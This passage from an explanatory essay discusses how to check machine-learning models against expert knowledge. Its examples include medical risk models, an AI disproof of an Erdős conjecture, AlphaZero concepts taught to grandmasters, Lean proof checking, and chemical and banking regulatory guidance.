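In the dementia study, the length of a short list of rules also predicted little about neurologists' willingness to use it, which depended more on the list's violations of medical knowledge. Lage and colleagues note that response time and perceived difficulty may be correlated partly because online participants earn more per hour when they finish quickly.

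Counting the errors that people catch is the most direct measure, but researchers can count only errors they know about. They could plant some by reversing a few curves in the pneumonia model and asking doctors to review all 56 terms. They would also have to count the correct curves that the doctors rejected, since a doctor who rejects every curve will catch every planted error. Some doctors could review the graphs in advance while others used the model on one patient after another, because the apartment experiments suggest that a formula can help people review a model in advance but hinder them when they apply it to individual cases.

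## When expert knowledge is wrong or missing

Researchers who plant errors in a model know which curves they reversed, but a doctor reviewing a real model can only compare it with what she believes. If she is wrong, a model that contains the same mistake will do better on this check than a correct one.

In the 1980s, many scientists expected beta-carotene, a nutrient in carrots and other vegetables, to protect smokers against lung cancer, because people who ate more of it got the disease less often. A model trained on dietary records would have learned this pattern, predicted held-back cases well and satisfied the constraint that more beta-carotene never raises the risk. But in an American trial, smokers and others at high risk who were given beta-carotene and vitamin A developed lung cancer 28% more often than those on a placebo and died 17% more often. The researchers stopped the trial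 early. The dietary records had agreed with the experts' expectations, but both were misleading about the effect of taking the pills.

Test accuracy may not expose a false belief either. In the dementia study, reversing every constraint lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points.

### The case for tested performance

Some critics of interpretability point out that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without an agreed explanation. Engineers can justify a bridge's design from theory because the relevant physics is nearly complete, but medical theory is much less reliable. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually have a mechanism in mind. For much of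 the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, but trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

On this view, tested performance should count for more than explanation. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because doctors can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed as a result. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) note in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that several authors have called the preference for interpretability a possible "lethal prejudice". The critics would rather have regulators approve a model the way they approve a drug, for a specific task and after a trial that compares it with current care and measures patient outcomes.

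One objection is that good performance on past data can hide the effects of treatment, as with asthma in the pneumonia model. The critics answer that the model was right about who dies under current care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different question. They add that a trial would reveal the problem. It probably would, but patients could die in the process. In the invented hospital from the section on causes, sending 100 asthmatics home would lead to about 23 extra deaths. If asthmatics were a tenth of the patients in the trial, these deaths would raise overall mortality by only 2.3 percentage points, and better decisions about other patients could hide the increase. Someone who read the model before the trial could keep asthmatics out of it or ask for a separate analysis of them.

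The argument is therefore strong against accepting an explanation in place of a trial, but much weaker against reading a model before a trial, since reading it takes a few hours and puts no patient at risk.

Hatherley and colleagues instead defend interpretability on the grounds that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box, and a system helps nobody if clinicians ignore it. Suppose clinicians are right 70% of the time without help. If they follow a 90% accurate black box in 60% of cases, they will be right 82% of the time. If they follow an 86% accurate readable model in 90% of cases, they will be right 84.4% of the time. But this reasoning supports anything that makes clinicians follow a system, including a persuasive but false explanation.

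*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes the related argument that separate explanations of black boxes, even approximate ones, can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. These benefits have to be tested for each kind of explanation, since heat maps did little to protect clinicians from the biased pneumonia model in the previous section.

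### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When a model seems to contradict a specialist, the first step is to check that the contradiction is in the model itself and not just in an explanation of it. Changing the input and watching the output usually settles this. If the contradiction is confirmed, the cause may be faulty data, a faulty model, a false expert belief or a real discovery.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
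|---|---|---|
| Faulty data | Find out how staff made the records, then look at data from a place with different recording or treatment | The pattern changes when the recording or treatment changes |
| Faulty model | Train the model again on fresh cases from the same source | The pattern disappears, although nothing about the source has changed |
| False expert belief | Test the belief itself, if possible with an intervention | The belief fails in the situation it was supposed to describe |
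| Real discovery | Use the pattern to predict something that existing knowledge does not, then check it on new cases | The prediction comes true |

Refuting a belief and making a discovery can happen together or separately. The beta-carotene trial refuted the belief that beta-carotene protects smokers, but it didn't show what does. A model might discover that a drug harms a small group of patients even though doctors are right that it helps on average.

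The easiest way to test a mismatch between a model and expert knowledge is to check whether it recurs in new cases, which rules out many accidental patterns. Suppose that 5 out of 100 mismatches reflect something true, and that a new sample confirms 90% of the true patterns and 10% of the others. About 4.5 true patterns and 9.5 false ones will pass, so a pattern that passes has only about a one in three chance of being true. If it also passes on a second independent sample, the chance rises to about 80%.

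This calculation assumes that false patterns are accidents of one sample. But a pattern produced by the way hospitals treat patients will recur in data from other hospitals that treat patients the same way. Asthma was also associated with fewer deaths in the Spanish records, two decades after the American project. More data of the same kind can't show whether such a pattern is a discovery or a fault in the data. That requires data from a place where the treatment differs, or a trial that changes it.

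The tests would be fairly easy for the Christchurch earthquake model, which predicted a lower risk of spreading at the 21 sites with very shallow groundwater. Drilling at those sites would show whether the soil is unusually resistant. If it is, the data lack an important input, and the engineers are still right that shallow water raises the risk for any given type of soil. If the soil is ordinary, engineers could check sites with shallow water in other earthquakes. More spreading there would suggest that the model had learned a chance pattern in the 21 cases.

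### A conjecture that a model disproved

Mathematics has an unusually clear case of a model being right when the accepted view was wrong. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with a spacing of one unit gives nearly $2n$ pairs. A finer grid gives more. With a spacing of one fifth of a unit, two points are one unit apart if they are separated by five steps along one axis, or by three steps along one axis and four along the other. Each point away from the edge is then one unit from 12 others, so a large grid gives nearly $6n$ pairs.

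Still finer grids give more partners per point, but the number grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, so that the number of pairs is at most

$$n^{1+o(1)}$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Mathematicians widely believed this for decades. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved it. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's proof constructs arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero.

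The original proof gives no value for $\delta$, but a hypothetical value shows why the belief could last so long. If $\delta$ were 0.01, the number of points would have to grow by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, for the number of partners per point to double, so no arrangement that anyone could draw would have looked like a counterexample.

Of the four possible causes, only a false belief fits. No data were involved that could have been faulty, and the proof rules out a mistake by the model. A test that scored the model by its agreement with mathematicians would have marked the correct answer wrong. But mathematicians knew the conjecture was unproved, so their belief in it was a weaker kind of expert knowledge than a physical law such as the conservation of mass.

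### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If a model contains knowledge that experts lack, they may be able to learn it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. It was trained without human games, so the chess concepts it uses need not match those in textbooks.

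The researchers looked for concepts in the network's internal activations. They compared the activations $z^+$ along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with the activations $z^-$ along one that it rejected. In simplified form, they then solved

$$\min_{v}\; \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to } v \cdot z^+ \ge v \cdot z^- + 1 \text{ for every pair}$$

The vector $v$ represents the concept and must give every preferred line a higher score than its rejected alternative. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of its entries keeps most of them at zero. Suppose a network has three units. In one position, the activations are (3, 1, 4) for the preferred line and (1, 1, 5) for the rejected one, and in another they are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). The solution is $v = (0.5, 0, 0)$, which scores the first pair 1.5 and 0.5 and the second pair 1 and 0, so the concept depends only on the first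 unit. Because the problem is convex, a computer can reliably find the best solution. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of the work, compares the search for useful concepts to finding a needle in a haystack.

Many vectors that satisfy these conditions are useless to a human player, so the researchers kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and then choose better moves in new positions. They also removed concepts already present in human games.

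Four grandmasters then took part in a three-phase study. They first solved positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's play in those positions, and finally solved new positions based on the same concepts.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| First grandmaster | 0% | 42% |
| Second grandmaster | 33% | 58% |
| Third grandmaster | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth grandmaster | 38% | 44% |

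The percentages fit 12 positions per phase for three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 afterwards. All four players improved, but if each had been equally likely to get better or worse, this would still happen one time in 16. They may also have improved because they got used to the task, or because the later positions were easier. A group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's play would have helped to rule out these explanations. The teaching failed for one of the concepts.

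A correct answer in this study meant choosing AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how far the grandmasters agreed with the model. This reverses the usual check of a model against expert knowledge. AlphaZero's wins make agreement a reasonable measure, but a grandmaster who chose a different and equally good move would have lost a mark. The study doesn't show whether the players won more games afterwards.

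Some of AlphaZero's plans broke accepted principles of chess. If grandmasters had judged its ideas by those principles, they would have rejected some of the ones most worth learning. They could take these plans seriously because any chess plan can be tested easily and impartially by playing it against strong opponents.

Checking for known concepts may also reveal less about a strong network's later layers than about its earlier ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers but only 50–65% from its deeper layers, which are closest to the choice of move. The deeper layers may use concepts that humans lack, or they may store the familiar ones in a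 form that is harder to read.

### Systems that outperform doctors

Chess programs overtook grandmasters long ago, and AI systems now outperform doctors on some diagnostic tests. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, introduced Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which asks questions and orders tests in a simulated case before giving a diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that 21 doctors got 19.9% right but had to work without textbooks, search engines or colleagues.

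The comparison therefore probably overstates the system's lead over doctors in ordinary practice. Still, agreement with these doctors would be a poor measure of the system, because a system that copied them exactly would agree with them every time but be right only 20% of the time. At those rates, the actual system and the doctors could both be right in at most 20% of cases and both wrong in at most 15%, so their diagnoses could match in at most 35%.

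The same figures suggest that doctors working under those restrictions should be careful about overruling such a system. If the system's mistakes were unrelated to the doctors', the system would be right and the doctor wrong in 68% of cases ($0.85 \times 0.80$), and the reverse would happen in 3% ($0.15 \times 0.20$). Even if their mistakes overlapped in the way least favourable to the system, cases where only the system was right would be more than five times as common as cases where only the doctor was right.

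A doctor's knowledge can still be a useful check. The figures are averages over whole diagnoses, while a doctor may be nearly certain about one detail, such as that a test result belongs to another patient. A doctor who overrules the system only for reasons this specific could improve on it.

The cases were also simulations with a known final diagnosis. The system's advice did not affect any patient's outcome, so the study is not the kind of trial that the critics of interpretability ask for.

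### What a proof checker can certify

In mathematics, people can confirm that a system is right even when it is better at mathematics than they are. One way is to use Lean, a program that checks proofs. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program then confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and whether or not a specialist finds the idea natural.

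A proof that passes shows that the theorem is true. Experts who study the proof can also learn why the theorem is true and perhaps use the same idea elsewhere.

Some specialists already place a lot of trust in such checks. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI proof of a theorem in his own field. He had proved a weaker version in 2016, in which a certain quantity shrinks polynomially (like $1/n$) instead of exponentially (like $1/2^n$). When the computer scientist Lijie Chen sent him a write-up of the AI's proof, he presumed it was correct before he had studied it, and mentioned that there was reportedly a Lean version.

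People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. So a careless statement can differ from the intended one, and Lean will still accept a valid proof of it. But reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than checking the whole proof.

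Medical claims don't follow from agreed axioms, so researchers have to observe patients to find out, for example, whether asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A formal proof can establish facts about a medical model, such as that its predicted risk never falls as blood pressure rises, but it can't establish that the true risk behaves the same way.

The nearest medical substitute for a proof checker is a randomised trial, which gives weaker assurance. Lean certifies an individual proof, whereas a trial, or a score of 83%, measures how often a system is right across many cases without identifying the 17% it gets wrong. The result may also no longer hold if the patients or their treatment change. Expert knowledge is therefore needed more in medicine than in mathematics, even though it is less secure there.

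### Mechanism in chemical regulation

Regulators have had to decide how much an explanation should count when a model already predicts well. Chemical regulators use models that predict from a substance's structure whether it is likely to be toxic. The technical name is (quantitative) structure–activity relationship models, or (Q)SARs. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list five kinds of information that should accompany such a model:

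- a defined endpoint, meaning the property that it predicts;
- an unambiguous algorithm;
- a defined domain of applicability, meaning the kinds of chemical for which its predictions are reliable;
- appropriate measures of its fit, robustness and predictive power;
- "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible".

Only the last item has such a qualification. According to the accompanying notes, science can't always supply a mechanism, one model may have several possible mechanisms, and a model without one may still be useful. The item is meant to make developers consider a mechanism and document what they find.

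The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) explains how assessors should judge this item. For a model based on fragments of molecules, a developer might explain how a fragment reacts in the body. For an equation, she might explain the physical meaning of each input and link it to a way of causing harm. She should also state whether she chose the mechanism before building the model or worked it out afterwards. This distinction is sensible because a mechanism found afterwards may be no more than a plausible story. The physicians who reviewed the intensive-care model noticed themselves inventing such stories for its curves. Assessors can accept a model that doesn't meet every requirement if its purpose allows this and the exception has a valid justification.

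These principles are still in use. The OECD published a second edition of the framework in 2024. The British Committee on Mutagenicity's *COM guidance statement (G11)* (February 2026), which covers models that predict whether a chemical damages genes, recommends validating them against the same five principles. The committee also wants experts to examine the output of statistical models to make sure that a correlation in the training data reflects a cause rather than a coincidence.

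To predict whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria, the committee recommends using two complementary models. Under the international guideline on impurities in medicines, one applies rules written by experts and the other learns statistically from data. If each missed 20% of harmful chemicals and their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would miss only 4%. Using both also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 15% of harmless chemicals, again with unrelated mistakes, at least one would flag about 28%. Using both provides some protection against expert error, because the statistical model can flag a chemical for which the experts have no rule.

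Chemical regulators can be flexible about mechanism partly because they can test a model's performance well. The Ames test exposes bacteria to a chemical and counts mutations, and most models now predict its results about as well as repeated tests agree. The committee reports that models of other kinds of genetic damage are less reliable. A convincing mechanism would be more valuable for those models, although it would not make up for poor predictions.

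### Conceptual soundness in American banks

Bank supervisors in the United States have also changed how much weight they give to theory. Their 2011 guidance came close to requiring agreement with domain knowledge. It asked banks to check a model's "conceptual soundness", and in particular that the judgement behind its design was consistent with published research and sound industry practice. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the 2011 guidance. The other two federal banking agencies issued the same revision.

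Conceptual soundness is still part of validation, and banks should still assess and document a model's assumptions, data and design. But the new paragraph doesn't mention consistency with published research. It says a review of the theory "may be important for some models". For others, it suggests measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical.

The guidance also asks for outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what later happened. When a model relies heavily on expert judgement, this comparison is meant to test that judgement too. For example, a bank that forces predicted risk to rise with an applicant's debts should check whether applicants with larger debts did default more often, because overall accuracy may not reveal a wrong constraint. Loan data are also incomplete, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused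 would have repaid.

The new guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because the agencies consider both new and quickly changing. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency says the agencies plan to request information about how banks use these systems. Until the agencies issue something more specific, each bank must decide for itself how to check a language model that gives fluent reasons for its answers.
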